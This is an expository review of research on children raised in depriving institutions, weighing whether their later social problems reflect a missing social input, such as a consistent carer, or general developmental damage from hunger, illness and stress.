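# Separating missing social input from general developmental damage in studies of deprived children

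## Why the effects of deprivation are hard to divide among causes

Studies of deprived children follow people who spent their first months or years without the care that most families give, usually in orphanages or other residential institutions. Until the early twentieth century, 50% to 70% of children in these institutions died, largely from poor food and bad sanitation. Better nursing and nutrition then kept most of them alive, but from the 1930s to the 1960s researchers found serious developmental delays among them. Most industrialised countries replaced their orphanages with foster care. Research revived in the early 1990s, when families abroad began adopting children from institutions in Eastern Europe after communist governments fell there. Gunnar and Reid (2019) recount this history and review the later research in *Early Deprivation Revisited*.

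In *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1*, a review for a *Lancet* commission, van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020) pooled studies from around the world. They found strong negative associations between institutional care and children's physical growth, cognition and attention, and smaller ones with social and emotional development and mental health. These broad findings are in little doubt, but the meaning of the social ones is disputed. One interpretation is that the children lacked social input, meaning experience that comes from other people, such as a consistent carer, a response to distress, conversation, play and moral correction. The other is that they suffered general developmental damage, meaning harm to body or brain that impairs many abilities at once, whatever its cause. Some writers extend the first interpretation much further, to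 a conclusion about where human values come from.

### The inference and its weak joint

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Children in severely depriving institutions lacked certain social experiences, such as a consistent carer who came when they cried.
2. The same children later showed altered social behaviour.
3. Therefore those social experiences are needed for human values to form.

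An earlier, more modest version of the argument appears in a 1952 report to the World Health Organization by the British psychiatrist John Bowlby. He observed that most children in institutions had no chance to form a stable attachment (a lasting bond with a particular carer), even where staff met their physical needs. Robert McCall, in *Research, Practice, and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children*, traces the field's main theory back to that observation. Bowlby argued that missing relationships probably contributed to the children's delays. Step 3 is a stronger claim because it uses "needed" rather than "contributed", and it concerns values rather than development.

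Something other than the lack of a carer may have altered the children's behaviour, because children who lacked a carer also lacked much else. Nelson's *A Neurobiological Perspective on Early Human Deprivation* describes the worst institutions, where each carer had more than fifteen children, the food was substandard, and there were few adults for the children to hear speaking. Infants lay for long periods in cribs under white ceilings while nobody held or touched them.

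Malnutrition might alter social behaviour by itself, since Nelson counts adequate nutrition among the inputs that a developing brain depends on, along with a carer, sensory stimulation and language. Children can be malnourished even on an adequate diet, because, as Gunnar and Reid point out, group rearing brings disease, intestinal parasites and stress, which all make it harder for the gut to absorb nutrients. Small size can also have causes other than hunger. *Emotional Deprivation in Children*, a review of growth failure, describes children from Romanian orphanages who were short for their age but had a normal weight for their length, a pattern that hunger alone does not explain well.

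The effects of missed experience are hard to separate from those of chronic stress. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, a study of young adults who had been adopted out of severe deprivation, found that their brains were smaller than those of adoptees without that history. Each additional month of deprivation was associated with a smaller brain. The paper offers several explanations. The brain may have missed experiences that normal development requires; it may have adapted in advance to a harsh future; or it may carry "neural scars", perhaps from the toxic effects of stress. The association with duration fits any of these, since longer deprivation meant both more missed experience and more stress.

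Cognitive delay could also cause social difficulties indirectly. Many children who have left institutions get on badly with other children. Gunnar and Reid note that symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) predict these problems in children who have left institutions, just as they do in other children. They suggest that the problems may arise from deficits in attention and thinking rather than directly from institutional care.

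Finally, a child's disability may predate the institution. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report that children with disabilities are overrepresented in institutions worldwide. Gunnar and Reid add that some countries place disabled or HIV-infected children in institutions because they believe institutions have more resources for them. Similarly, *Discriminating the Effects of Prenatal Alcohol Exposure* reports that clinicians cannot tell whether a cognitive deficit comes from alcohol before birth or under-stimulation after it.

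### Some causal vocabulary

A *confounder* is a separate cause of the outcome that tends to occur together with the cause under study. Disability is an obvious candidate because it can lead parents to give up a child and can also alter the child's social behaviour wherever the child grows up. A *mediator* is a step on the path by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose an infant learns to talk late because nobody talks to them, and then has trouble playing with other children because of the delay. Late language mediates the effect of the missing conversation on play.

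To estimate the effect of not having carers, a researcher should adjust for confounders, such as disability, but not for mediators, such as late language. Adjusting for late language would remove part of the effect being studied. Cognitive delay is hard to handle because it can play both roles, even in one child. It may result partly from hunger, which would make it a confounder, and partly from not being talked to, which would make it a mediator.

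Life in a bad orphanage is almost by definition a *bundled exposure*, meaning that several possible causes occur together. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the effect each cause produced by comparing exposed with unexposed children.

Medical researchers usually deal with confounding by *random assignment*, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, so that the groups differ on average in nothing else. For example, vitamin E appeared to protect the heart in observational studies, but randomised trials later suggested that it did not (Thapar and Rutter, 2019, *Do natural experiments have an important future*). Researchers cannot ethically assign infants to an orphanage at random, but under strict conditions they can randomly assign children already in institutions to foster care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project (BEIP) did this in a trial that compared foster care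 with continued institutional care.

When researchers cannot randomise, they can sometimes use a *natural experiment*, a situation they did not create that varies one cause while leaving others roughly alike. Thapar and Rutter give the example of a long-running American study of more than 1,000 children, during which a casino opened on a Native American reserve and raised the income of about a quarter of the families. Conduct disorder and oppositional behaviour fell among those families' children, but anxiety and depression did not. The extra money seems to have worked by giving parents more time for their children and allowing closer supervision, which makes parenting a mediator. Thapar and Rutter also count as a natural experiment the English and Romanian Adoptees study (ERA), which followed children adopted into the UK from Romania after 1989, because the children entered institutions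 very early and almost none left before the regime fell.

Designs like these give strong evidence that deprivation itself did harm, but much weaker evidence about which part of it did. A move from a Romanian institution to a family changed a child's food, medical care, conversation and carers on the same day, so choosing at random which children moved first doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

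Statistical adjustment is weaker still. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues doubt that controlling for measured differences between groups can ever establish which cause is responsible, and Thapar and Rutter give an example that supports this doubt. Children whose mothers smoked in pregnancy have more symptoms of ADHD, and adjusting for the parents' psychiatric problems and social class had not removed the link. Yet among families who had used fertility treatment, the link appeared only where mother and child were genetically related, which suggests that it comes from shared genes rather than exposure to smoke in the womb.

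Differences between children with long and short institutional stays may not be due to the length of the stay. If better-functioning children leave sooner, length of stay partly measures how well a child was doing to begin with. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues also could not separate how long children had spent in institutions from how old they were during that time.

### Levels of deprivation

One way to separate the causes is to compare institutions that deprived children of different things. McCall complains that most studies record only whether children were in institutional care, without describing what they experienced there. In 2001, the American psychologist Megan Gunnar proposed a finer scheme that sorts institutions into three levels by the needs they fail to meet. Later users of the scheme pointed out that a fourth level is logically possible, in which children have stable carers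 and lack only an ordinary family life.

| Level | Food and health care | Stimulation and personal care | Stable relationships | Ordinary family life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global deprivation | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| 2. Physical needs met | Adequate | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| 3. All but stable relationships | Adequate | Adequate | Lacking | Lacking |
| 4. Hypothetical | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Lacking |

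Global deprivation here means a lack of food, health care, stimulation and personal care together, as in the Romanian institutions of the 1980s. Whether deprivation is global matters. In *A new look at the supposed risks of early institutional rearing*, Woodhouse, Miah and Rutter (2017) compared long-term studies of children from institutions in Romania, Greece and Hong Kong/China and called the contrast between the studies' findings striking.

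Subtracting the harm found where staff met children's physical needs from the harm found under global deprivation would not isolate the effect of hunger and illness, because the institutions in the table also differed in staffing. McCall reports ratios of 10 to 30 children per carer in globally depriving institutions, against three to six in those where the deprivation was mainly psychosocial. The difference in harm would therefore also reflect the hungrier children having less of a carer's time.

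### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that children with no deprivation average 100 on a test of social behaviour, and that researchers could find the following four groups, alike in every other respect.

| Group (invented scores) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Enough food, consistent carer | 100 |
| Underfed only | 95 |
| No consistent carer only | 88 |
| Underfed and no consistent carer | 80 |

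Hunger alone lowers the score from 100 to 95, a loss of 5 points. The lack of a carer alone lowers it from 100 to 88, a loss of 12. If the two harms added up, children with both would lose 17 points and score 83. They score 80, and statisticians call the extra 3-point loss an interaction. Perhaps a hungry infant cries more and suffers more when nobody comes.

Now remove the middle two groups. What remains is a comparison of 100 with 80, which is roughly what a study has when it sets children from globally depriving institutions beside children from ordinary families. The gap is 20. Write *F* for the effect of food, *C* for the effect of the carer and *X* for the extra cost of having both deprivations. The study yields a single equation:

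*F* + *C* + *X* = 20

The true values 5, 12 and 3 add up to 20. So do 20, 0 and 0, which would mean the missing carer had no effect, and 0, 20 and 0, which would mean hunger had none. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the total, but would not show how to divide it. Adding children who left halfway through does not help either if each month takes away food and care together, because a score of 90 for those children gives a loss of 10 points that is just as hard to divide.

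Even with data from all four groups, the share of the harm due to hunger has no single value. Proper food would have raised the score of the children with both deprivations by 8 points, from 80 to 88. A consistent carer would have raised it by 15, from 80 to 95. These gains add up to 23, more than the whole gap, because each includes the extra 3 points and the sum counts them twice.

The choice of comparison children can also change the size of the gap. McCall notes that studies sometimes compare adoptees with the birth children of adoptive parents, who tend to be well off and whose children tend to score above average. If these birth children averaged 105 on the imaginary test, the gap would grow to 25 with no change in the deprived children's scores.

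Experiments on animals come closest to supplying the missing groups. In one procedure, researchers keep an infant rat in a cup in warm water, feed it through a tube and wipe it several times a day, so that it has food and warmth but no mother. Such rats grow up anxious, with poor executive functions (the skills of holding attention and controlling impulses), impaired responses to reward and a blunted stress-hormone response. Gunnar and Reid conclude from this and similar work that confounders are unlikely to explain many of the outcomes seen in children. *Case report*, an account of reforms in institutions in Kazakhstan, goes further and attributes the children's deficits mainly to the social and behavioural rearing environment, with some effect from genetics, birth circumstances, medical care and nutrition. That may well be right about the deficits as a whole, but it does not separate the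 effects of conversation, play, touch and a consistent carer, which are all part of the rearing environment, and step 1 of the argument concerns particular social experiences.

The word "values" in step 3 also needs clarifying. An ability is something a person can do, such as working out what another person believes. A motive is what moves a person to act, such as a wish for company or concern at someone's pain. A moral norm is a rule that a person holds to be right, such as not hurting the weak. Behaviour is what an observer can see, and any of these can lie behind the same behaviour. For example, children from institutions are often observed walking off with strangers. Such a child may be unable to tell a stranger's role from a parent's, or may know the difference and want attention from any adult. Gunnar and Reid describe this friendliness as a failure "to recognize or respond to" social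 boundaries and norms, which covers two different conditions. A child who doesn't recognise a boundary lacks an ability, but one who recognises it and walks on may lack only a reason to stop. The boundary is a convention about wariness, and a child can ignore it while firmly believing that hurting people is wrong.

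## The case that a specific social input was missing

### Goldfarb, Spitz and Bowlby

The idea that infants need one continuing carer, and not just good care, took shape in the 1940s. In New York, the psychologist William Goldfarb compared two groups of fifteen foster children. One group had spent roughly their first three years in an institution before joining foster families, while the other had lived with foster families almost from the start. At about the age of twelve, the children from the institution had much lower IQs. They also concentrated poorly, craved affection without forming close ties, and showed little guilt when they broke rules. Both groups had lived in families for years by then, so Goldfarb attributed the difference to the first three years.

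In a 1945 paper, the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared a foundling home, where each nurse looked after about eight babies, with the nursery of a women's prison, where mothers looked after their own. Spitz reported that both places were clean and fed the babies properly. Over the first year, the average developmental quotient (a score on which 100 is normal for the child's age) fell from 124 to 72 in the foundling home but stayed slightly above 100 in the prison. The comparison was clever because both groups lived in institutions. But the prison babies also had more to look at and were handled more. Staff at the foundling home hung sheets over the cot rails, so the babies saw little but the ceiling. A measles epidemic also killed many of the foundling home babies.

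In 1939, Bowlby and two colleagues warned in a letter that evacuating British children aged two to five would cause major psychological problems (Verhulst, 2017, *Early life deprivation*). In 1944, Bowlby published a study comparing 44 young thieves at a London clinic with 44 other patients who did not steal. He called 14 of the thieves "affectionless", meaning that they lacked normal affection, shame and a sense of responsibility. Twelve of these 14 had spent a long period apart from their mother or foster mother before the age of five, compared with five of the other 30 thieves and two of the 44 children who did not steal.

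Bowlby's report to the World Health Organization, published in 1951, drew on all this work. Goldfarb's children had families later, so a lack of family life in later childhood did not seem to explain the harm. Institutional life as such did not seem to explain it either, because Spitz's prison babies did well in an institution. Bowlby thought the harm came from the lack of a lasting relationship with one person in the early years. He believed that children come to care about other people, and to mind their disapproval, through such a relationship. He wrote that mother-love in childhood is "as important for mental health as are vitamins and proteins for physical health".

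The link from deprivation to values starts with Bowlby's study of juvenile thieves, because the children he called affectionless lacked guilt and concern rather than skill. The evidence for this link was thin. Bowlby both diagnosed the children and took their histories, so knowing about a separation could have influenced his diagnosis. Children separated from their mothers had often also been ill in hospital or passed through several homes, which could have affected them too.

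### The design of the English and Romanian Adoptees study

Bowlby's comparison with vitamins suggests a better test. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, with bleeding gums and slow-healing wounds, whereas starvation wastes the whole body. A doctor who sees scurvy can therefore infer what the diet lacked. If deprived children showed an unusual set of problems, rather than more of every problem, that might likewise point to a missing social input.

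ERA made such a test possible. Its founder, the British psychiatrist Michael Rutter, did not follow Bowlby, and in his 1972 book *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed* he had objected that the term "maternal deprivation" lumped many different experiences together. The ERA team recruited 165 children who came to the UK from Romania between February 1990 and September 1992, aged up to 43 months. The team chose similar numbers of children who had arrived before six months of age, between six and 24 months, and later. Most of the children had lived in institutions, which they had entered at an average age of about ten days, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, a later paper on part of the sample. A child's age on arrival was therefore close to the length of the deprivation.

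Rutter (1998), in *Developmental Catch-up, and Deficit, Following Adoption after Severe Global Early Privation*, reported on the 111 children who arrived before the age of two. On arrival, about half were below the third percentile for British children of their age in height, in weight, in head circumference and in development. Many had repeated gut and chest infections. They then joined families who were mostly well off and stable, and only one adoption in the whole study broke down.

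For comparison, the team recruited 52 children born in the UK and adopted before six months, none of whom had been deprived. Adoption itself cannot explain a difference between the groups. In later analyses the researchers usually pooled these 52 with the 67 Romanian adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution, and compared them with the 98 Romanian adoptees who had spent longer in one. Of the 67, 21 had come straight from their family homes.

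### An unusual profile

Most kinds of adversity raise the risk of most kinds of psychiatric problem. Abuse and threatening life events, for example, each precede a wide range of disorders. The ERA researchers therefore had reason to expect higher rates of every kind of problem among the deprived children. The table gives the rates they found at age six for all the Romanian adoptees together, including those who arrived very young.

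| Problem at age six | Adoptees from Romania | Adoptees born in the UK | More common with later arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibited social behaviour | 20.7% | 3.8% | Yes |
| Inattention and overactivity | 25.3% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Quasi-autism | 12.1% | 0% | Yes |
| Cognitive impairment | 14.0% | 2.0% | Yes |
| Difficulties with other children | 18.9% | 9.6% | No |
| Conduct problems | 8.0% | 9.6% | No |
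| Emotional problems | 3.7% | 9.6% | No |

Difficulties with other children were about twice as common in the Romanian group, but with samples this small the gap could be due to chance. There was no sign of an increase in conduct or emotional problems.

Disinhibited social behaviour means approaching and going off with strangers without the usual wariness. Quasi-autism is autism-like behaviour after severe early deprivation. In *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) count 20 children who met full diagnostic criteria and eight more identified by questionnaire, together about one in six of the Romanian adoptees. All had been deprived for more than six months. Unlike most autistic children, they approached people readily, and boys outnumbered girls by less than is usual in autism.

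The Romanian adoptees also had unusual combinations of problems. When UK adoptees had several problems, these usually included a conduct or emotional problem, whereas Romanian adoptees with several problems almost always had some mixture of disinhibited behaviour, inattention and quasi-autism. Nearly half of the affected Romanian adoptees had a problem in only one area, which would be unexpected if a single injury had impaired every ability.

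Rutter, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2010) called the first four problems in the table "deprivation-specific psychological patterns", a phrase they also used as their title, *Deprivation-specific psychological patterns*. After following the children to age 15, they concluded that there was strong evidence that the patterns were real and that institutional deprivation had caused them.

This profile is quite different from Bowlby's description of the affectionless child. At age six, the Romanian adoptees did no worse than the UK adoptees on questions about conduct, which covered stealing, lying, bullying and a lack of consideration for others. Conduct problems became more common by age 11, but Rutter and colleagues found that they were most closely associated with inattention and overactivity. A restless child may get into trouble and still feel guilt, and ERA's later questionnaire on callous-unemotional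 traits (low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others) gives more direct evidence on that difference.

### The six-month threshold and what lasted

The researchers found that, at ages 11 and 15, children who had left institutions before six months had about as few problems as the UK adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had many more, but within this group each further month added little. For example, among adoptees with more than six months of deprivation, the young people with quasi-autism had spent an average of 18.5 months in institutions, and those without it 19.3 months.

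Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues followed the adoptees to ages 22 to 25 in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (2017). About three-quarters were still taking part. Symptoms of autism, disinhibited behaviour, and inattention and overactivity remained more common in the group with more than six months of deprivation. The researchers wrote that the effects of long deprivation "seem insusceptible to years of nurturance and support". In the long-deprivation group, 36% were unemployed, compared with 14% of UK adoptees, and 43% had used mental health services between the ages of 15 and 23, compared with about 10%. But 15 people, a fifth of the group, had been free of all the measured problems at every assessment.

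Cognitive impairment, one of the original four patterns, had fallen to normal rates by adulthood. Emotional problems had been no more common than usual at six, but were now three to four times as common as in the other groups. This late rise weakens the claim that deprivation does not affect emotional life, although the rise may be a secondary effect. Later work on the same adoptees traced a path from deprivation to early developmental problems, then to bullying by other children, then to poor mental health in adulthood.

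The later follow-ups also made quasi-autism look less distinctive. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues found that it had largely persisted into adulthood, although Rutter's team had thought it was fading between the ages of four and six. Autistic symptoms were also somewhat raised among long-deprived adoptees who had never met the threshold for quasi-autism, which suggests a continuum. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a companion study that compared these adoptees with autistic people from the general community. The study found significant similarity in their overall profiles, despite some differences, such as in how their social difficulties changed over time.

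The 2026 paper also gives some reason to doubt that the problems are permanent. Adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 later improved more than those who had not in autistic symptoms, disinhibited behaviour, attention and IQ, even after the researchers allowed for length of deprivation. This help was not randomly assigned and went mostly to children with more symptoms. They had more room to improve, which may explain part of the association.

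### What a distinctive profile can show

ERA's evidence is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of general damage, in which deprivation harms every function about equally. If that version were right, conduct and emotional problems should have been more common at six, as the other four were, and the problems should have faded together. But cognitive impairment faded while disinhibited behaviour did not. A defender of the social explanation can add that two of the patterns involve dealing with other people, where a lack of social experience should do most harm. Disinhibited behaviour in particular looks like what might happen to a child who never had one adult to prefer over the rest.

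"Specific" has two meanings here. A pattern can be specific to deprivation, meaning that it is common after deprivation and rare after other misfortunes, or it can have a specific cause within deprivation, such as the lack of a continuing carer. ERA gives good evidence of the first, but the argument about values needs the second. The researchers acknowledged early on that they could not tell which aspect of deprivation mattered most, because they had not been able to study the children in the institutions. A doctor can infer a lack of vitamin C from scurvy only because other evidence has already shown that this lack causes scurvy. When ERA described quasi-autism, no such evidence yet tied it to a missing carer.

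A pattern of mainly social difficulties can also have a non-social cause. *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder* (Bölte, Girdler and Marschik, 2018) reviews factors that raise the chance of autism, including maternal diabetes, exposure to toxic chemicals, and the mother's use of the epilepsy drug valproate during pregnancy. None of these deprives a child of company, yet autism is partly defined by difficulty with social interaction. Harm that reaches the whole brain can affect some functions more than others, because some are more easily disturbed.

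The profile also includes inattention, overactivity and low IQ, which are not social problems in themselves and which a missing carer would not obviously explain. A lack of conversation and play could still cause them, but then the missing input would be stimulation from other people in general, rather than the one lasting carer that Bowlby's claim was about.

Verhulst suggests that disinhibited behaviour may be an adaptation rather than damage, since friendliness to every adult could help a child in a place where no carer stays. Social conditions would then be the cause, as Bowlby thought, but the child would have learned something from them rather than failed to develop. Verhulst doubts that adaptation explains everything, because emotional problems appeared only in adulthood. Parents' knowledge of their children's histories may also have affected the ratings of disinhibited behaviour,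 which researchers based on parents' accounts. The Mental Elf's *Early life deprivation, neurodevelopment, mental health and resilience* (2017), a blog commentary on the adult follow-up, points out that those who reported outcomes often knew these histories.

### What the threshold can show

The threshold near six months seems to fit a missing input better than accumulating harm. If each month in an institution did a little more damage, we would expect problems to increase steadily with length of stay. A sudden increase suggests a *sensitive period*, a time when the developing brain needs a certain kind of experience. Verhulst gives the example of amblyopia, or lazy eye, in which disturbed visual input, usually in the first year, leaves a child with poor sight. The timing fits a social input fairly well, because babies usually begin to prefer particular carers in the second half of their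 first year. A baby adopted at four months would have missed little of what a particular carer provides, however bad the institution was.

Length of stay measures every deprivation at once, so a sharp change in the results at around six months shows that something began to matter then, but not what it was. General harms can have thresholds too. For instance, babies are born with a store of iron that lasts roughly six months, so a bad diet could start to affect the brain at about the same age as the lack of a carer. Rutter and colleagues found the same boundary in head growth, even in children who had not been underfed. That counts against hunger as the whole explanation, but it also means the threshold is not specific to social behaviour.

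Not every result shows a clear step at six months. At age six, 78% of UK adoptees had none of the seven problems in the table, compared with 70% of children who left Romania before six months, 44% of those who left between six and 24 months, and 24% of those who left later. The share fell by 26 points across the supposed six-month threshold and by almost as much, 20 points, between the two later groups. *Child-parent attachment following early institutional deprivation* also reports that disturbances in attachment behaviour increased with the length of deprivation. Verhulst concludes that a cumulative effect remains possible.

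Time since adoption may explain part of the disagreement. At age six, a child who had arrived at three months had spent almost six years in a family, but one who had arrived at 42 months only two and a half. The late arrivals had had less time to recover, which could produce a slope at six that became a step by 11. If so, the step is the better guide to lasting harm, though it doesn't show what caused the harm.

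### What catch-up can show

Recovery after adoption seems at first to strongly support the case for missing input, because a loving family should not have been able to reverse permanent brain injury. By age four, children who had arrived before six months of age had almost completely caught up in growth and cognitive ability. Those who had arrived later, many of them severely delayed at first, averaged 92 on a test of cognitive ability, compared with 109 for the UK adoptees. Rutter attributed the remaining gap to early deprivation, with "psychological privation probably more important than nutritional privation".

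The recovery shows that much of the delay was reversible. But adoption changed everything in the children's surroundings at once, and a child who has been hungry and ill may become livelier and learn faster once fed and treated. The children's weight recovered over the same years as their development. One would expect children to catch up after such a change if almost any of the proposed causes were responsible, provided the damage was not permanent.

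The catch-up is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence for a missing social input. IQ recovered best, while disinhibited behaviour and autistic symptoms persisted through two decades of family life. If recovery indicates a missing input, the persistent social problems are not evidence of one. They could be evidence if persistence meant that the input came too late, but then the recovery of IQ would no longer support the theory. If both recovery and persistence count as support, neither result could have contradicted the theory.

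One possible answer is that the period for learning social wariness closes early, while the period for cognitive growth stays open much longer. Different abilities may well have different sensitive periods, as Verhulst notes of vision. But a researcher would have to establish when each period closes without relying on which problems lasted. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues could not do this with the Romanian adoptees, because nearly all were deprived from soon after birth, so those deprived for longer were also older when the deprivation ended.

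## The case for general damage, and the attempts to divide deprivation into kinds

### The early critics

Within a few years of Bowlby's report, critics reexamined Spitz's figures. Pinneau (1955), in *The infantile disorders of hospitalism and anaclitic depression*, objected that Spitz's accounts of his samples were inconsistent and gave little information about the babies' families. Much of the fall in test scores also came too early for separation from the mother to explain it. The University of Oregon's account of the study notes that Spitz never identified where or when he had tested his 164 infants, so readers had to take his word that food, hygiene and medical care were alike in both institutions.

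Pinneau's criticisms weakened the evidence that the absence of a mother had caused the harm, but they did not identify another cause. The psychologist Lawrence Casler proposed one in a 1961 monograph, *Maternal Deprivation*. He argued that babies cannot suffer from losing a mother until they have bonded with her, at about six months, yet babies in institutions fall behind earlier. He thought they had too little to see, hear and feel. Spitz's foundlings lay behind sheets hung over the cot rails, so their decline fits this explanation as well as it fits Bowlby's.

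Casler tested the idea in 1965 with a small group of babies in an institution. Those who received about twenty minutes of extra touch a day for ten weeks did better on developmental tests than the others, although nobody had taken on the role of a mother to them. By 1968 he had concluded that people do not need maternal love to function normally.

Casler's evidence counts against the need for one lasting carer, but less clearly against the need for social input. Almost everything that stimulates a young baby comes from a person, including the touch in Casler's experiment. To separate stimulation from company, a researcher would have to compare babies stimulated by people with babies stimulated as much by swings, mobiles and recorded sound.

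### Counting adversities

A broader alternative to Bowlby's theory is the *cumulative-risk* view, on which the number of adversities a child has suffered matters more than their type. *Beyond Cumulative Risk* (McLaughlin and Sheridan, 2016), which rejects this view, illustrates the scoring with two examples. A child who has experienced physical abuse, sexual abuse and domestic violence scores 3, as does a child who has experienced poverty, neglect and a mother's depression. Supporters usually explain the harm by chronic stress, which all these experiences could cause.

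The best-known evidence comes from the Adverse Childhood Experiences study, published in 1998, which asked more than 9,000 American adults about seven kinds of childhood adversity. Those who reported four or more kinds were four to twelve times as likely as those who reported none to have problems such as alcoholism, depression or a suicide attempt. *Measuring early experiences*, a review of research methods, calls the link between such counts and later ill health well established.

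If only the number of adversities mattered, the argument about values would be much weaker. Lacking a consistent carer would add one point to a child's total, like any other adversity, and what the carer provides would not be special.

But harm can rise with the number of adversities even when each does its own kind of damage. Suppose that only neglect harms language. Children with five adversities are more likely to have been neglected than children with one, so their language will be worse on average. A researcher who recorded only the totals would see language problems increase smoothly with the count. The researcher could use the count to predict which children will have problems, but not to tell which experience caused them.

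The combined effect of several adversities can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In 1979 Rutter reported that children with only one of six family adversities, such as overcrowding or severe conflict between the parents, had psychiatric disorders no more often than children with none. Children with two adversities had them about four times as often.

The unusual profile that ERA found at age six, with no increase in conduct or emotional problems, also fits poorly with the cumulative view, although the later rise in emotional problems fits it better. Counts are a poor tool for studying orphanages anyway, because they often include "institutional rearing" as a single item, although it combines most of the causes in dispute.

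### Rutter's reassessment

Other researchers tried to divide deprivation into kinds. Yarrow (1961), in *Maternal deprivation*, sorted the literature by whether the child had lived in an institution, been separated from the mother, been cared for by several mothers, or received poor care from one. Rutter went further and matched experiences to outcomes. In *Maternal Deprivation Reconsidered* (1972), he complained that people had blamed maternal deprivation for conditions as different as delinquency, depression and dwarfism. His book of the same year, *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed*, compared Bowlby's claims with Casler's and concluded that these conditions probably had different causes.

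| Outcome | Likely cause, according to Rutter | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acute distress on separation | A broken bond, with the mother or anyone else | Young children in hospitals and nurseries were less upset if a familiar person stayed with them |
| Delayed thinking and language | Too little stimulation, especially conversation | Extra stimulation raised test scores in institutions without giving the children a mother |
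| Stunted growth | Too little food | Undersized infants gained weight in hospital when staff fed them well but gave them little attention |
| Bed-wetting | Stressful events in the first few years | It was more common after early family break-up or hospital stays |
| Delinquency | Conflict at home | It was more common after divorce than after a parent's death |
| Affectionless character | Never having formed a bond in the first few years | Goldfarb's foster children, and case histories of children who had passed from one carer to another |

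If separation itself caused delinquency, losing a parent through death should have had a similar effect to losing one through divorce. Rutter also studied London families and found that boys separated from their parents because of conflict at home were more often antisocial, while boys separated by a holiday or a physical illness were not. Bowlby's young thieves may therefore have stolen because of the quarrels that preceded many separations.

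Rutter also distinguished losing a bond from never having had one, which he called *privation*. Most of the Romanian adoptees entered institutions within days of birth and so experienced privation. Evidence about children who grieve for a mother they knew does not straightforwardly apply to them.

Rutter's division helps the argument about values in one respect and weakens it in others. The only outcome he traced to a missing relationship, lack of guilt and affection, is also the one closest to values, though the relationship need not have been with the mother. But of the outcomes in the table, this one has the weakest evidence. Goldfarb's sample was tiny, and children who pass through many homes may do so partly because they are hard to live with. The evidence is better for growth, intelligence and delinquency, but Rutter found explanations for these that did not require a missing bond.

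### Deprivation and threat

The most influential recent division is the dimensional model, which McLaughlin and Sheridan first set out in 2014. It distinguishes *threat* (harm or the danger of harm) from *deprivation* (the absence of input that a child would normally receive). Physical abuse is mostly threat, and life in an institution is mostly deprivation, but a child can experience any amount of either.

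Threat and deprivation are supposed to act on the brain in different ways. A child in danger learns to detect danger quickly and react strongly to it, so threat should mainly alter fear and the handling of emotion. Deprivation should mainly affect language, memory, executive functions and learning from rewards, because the growing brain strengthens the connections it uses and prunes those it does not. In *The Value of Dimensional Models of Early Experience*, McLaughlin, Sheridan and colleagues (2021) compare this with vision. A lack of light reorganises an animal's visual cortex whether or not the animal is distressed by the dark, and a lack of conversation could likewise harm a child who never felt distressed by it. They accept that threat and deprivation share some effects, especially on the body's stress response.

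To test the model, researchers give each child a score for threat, *T*, and one for deprivation, *D*, and estimate both effects together:

outcome = *a* + *b*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *b*<sub>D</sub>*D* + error

Here *b*<sub>D</sub> is the expected difference in the outcome between two children whose deprivation scores differ by one point but who have experienced the same amount of threat. For language, *b*<sub>D</sub> should be large and *b*<sub>T</sub> small, with the reverse for fear learning.

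Researchers usually score threat by counting the types of violence a child has experienced, or how often violence occurred. Deprivation is harder to score because few large studies have recorded how much anyone talked to or played with the child. *Mediating mechanisms of the relationship between exposure to deprivation and threat*, which draws on a large British cohort, uses the family's socioeconomic resources as a stand-in for deprivation. More recent work treats low income only as something that makes deprivation more likely, according to *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control*.

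One study from 2020 counted five kinds of deprivation: neglect, reliance on government assistance, food insecurity, poorly educated parents and poverty. A score based on this count combines hunger with a lack of attention, the causes that a study of orphanages most needs to separate. Even a perfect test of deprivation against threat would leave them combined in *D*. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that splitting deprivation into cognitive, material and emotional kinds may be useful, and this would come closer to separating hunger from a lack of attention.

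### What the tests have found

Some of the results fit the model well. McLaughlin and Sheridan describe an experiment in which children learned that one signal came before something unpleasant and another was safe. Most children reacted more strongly to the first signal. Children who had experienced violence reacted about equally to both, but deprived children did not. In a separate task, children raised in institutions, unlike other children, did not respond faster when the reward was larger.

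*The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* (Wade, Wright and Finegold, 2022) reviews further evidence. Physically abused children recognise anger in a face sooner and more accurately than other children, but an early study did not find the same readiness to see anger in neglected children. Similarly, a 2019 review of 109 brain-imaging studies, led by McLaughlin, found changes in the circuits that detect threat consistently among children who had experienced violence, but not among deprived children.

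A 2021 meta-analysis of executive functions, led by Dylan Johnson with McLaughlin and Sheridan among its authors, found that deprived children scored about half a standard deviation below other children on working memory, and children who had experienced threat about 0.3 below. On impulse control, the gaps were about 0.4 and 0.3. Deprivation had the larger effect, as predicted, but threat also did considerable harm, so researchers cannot tell from poor executive functions which kind of adversity a child experienced.

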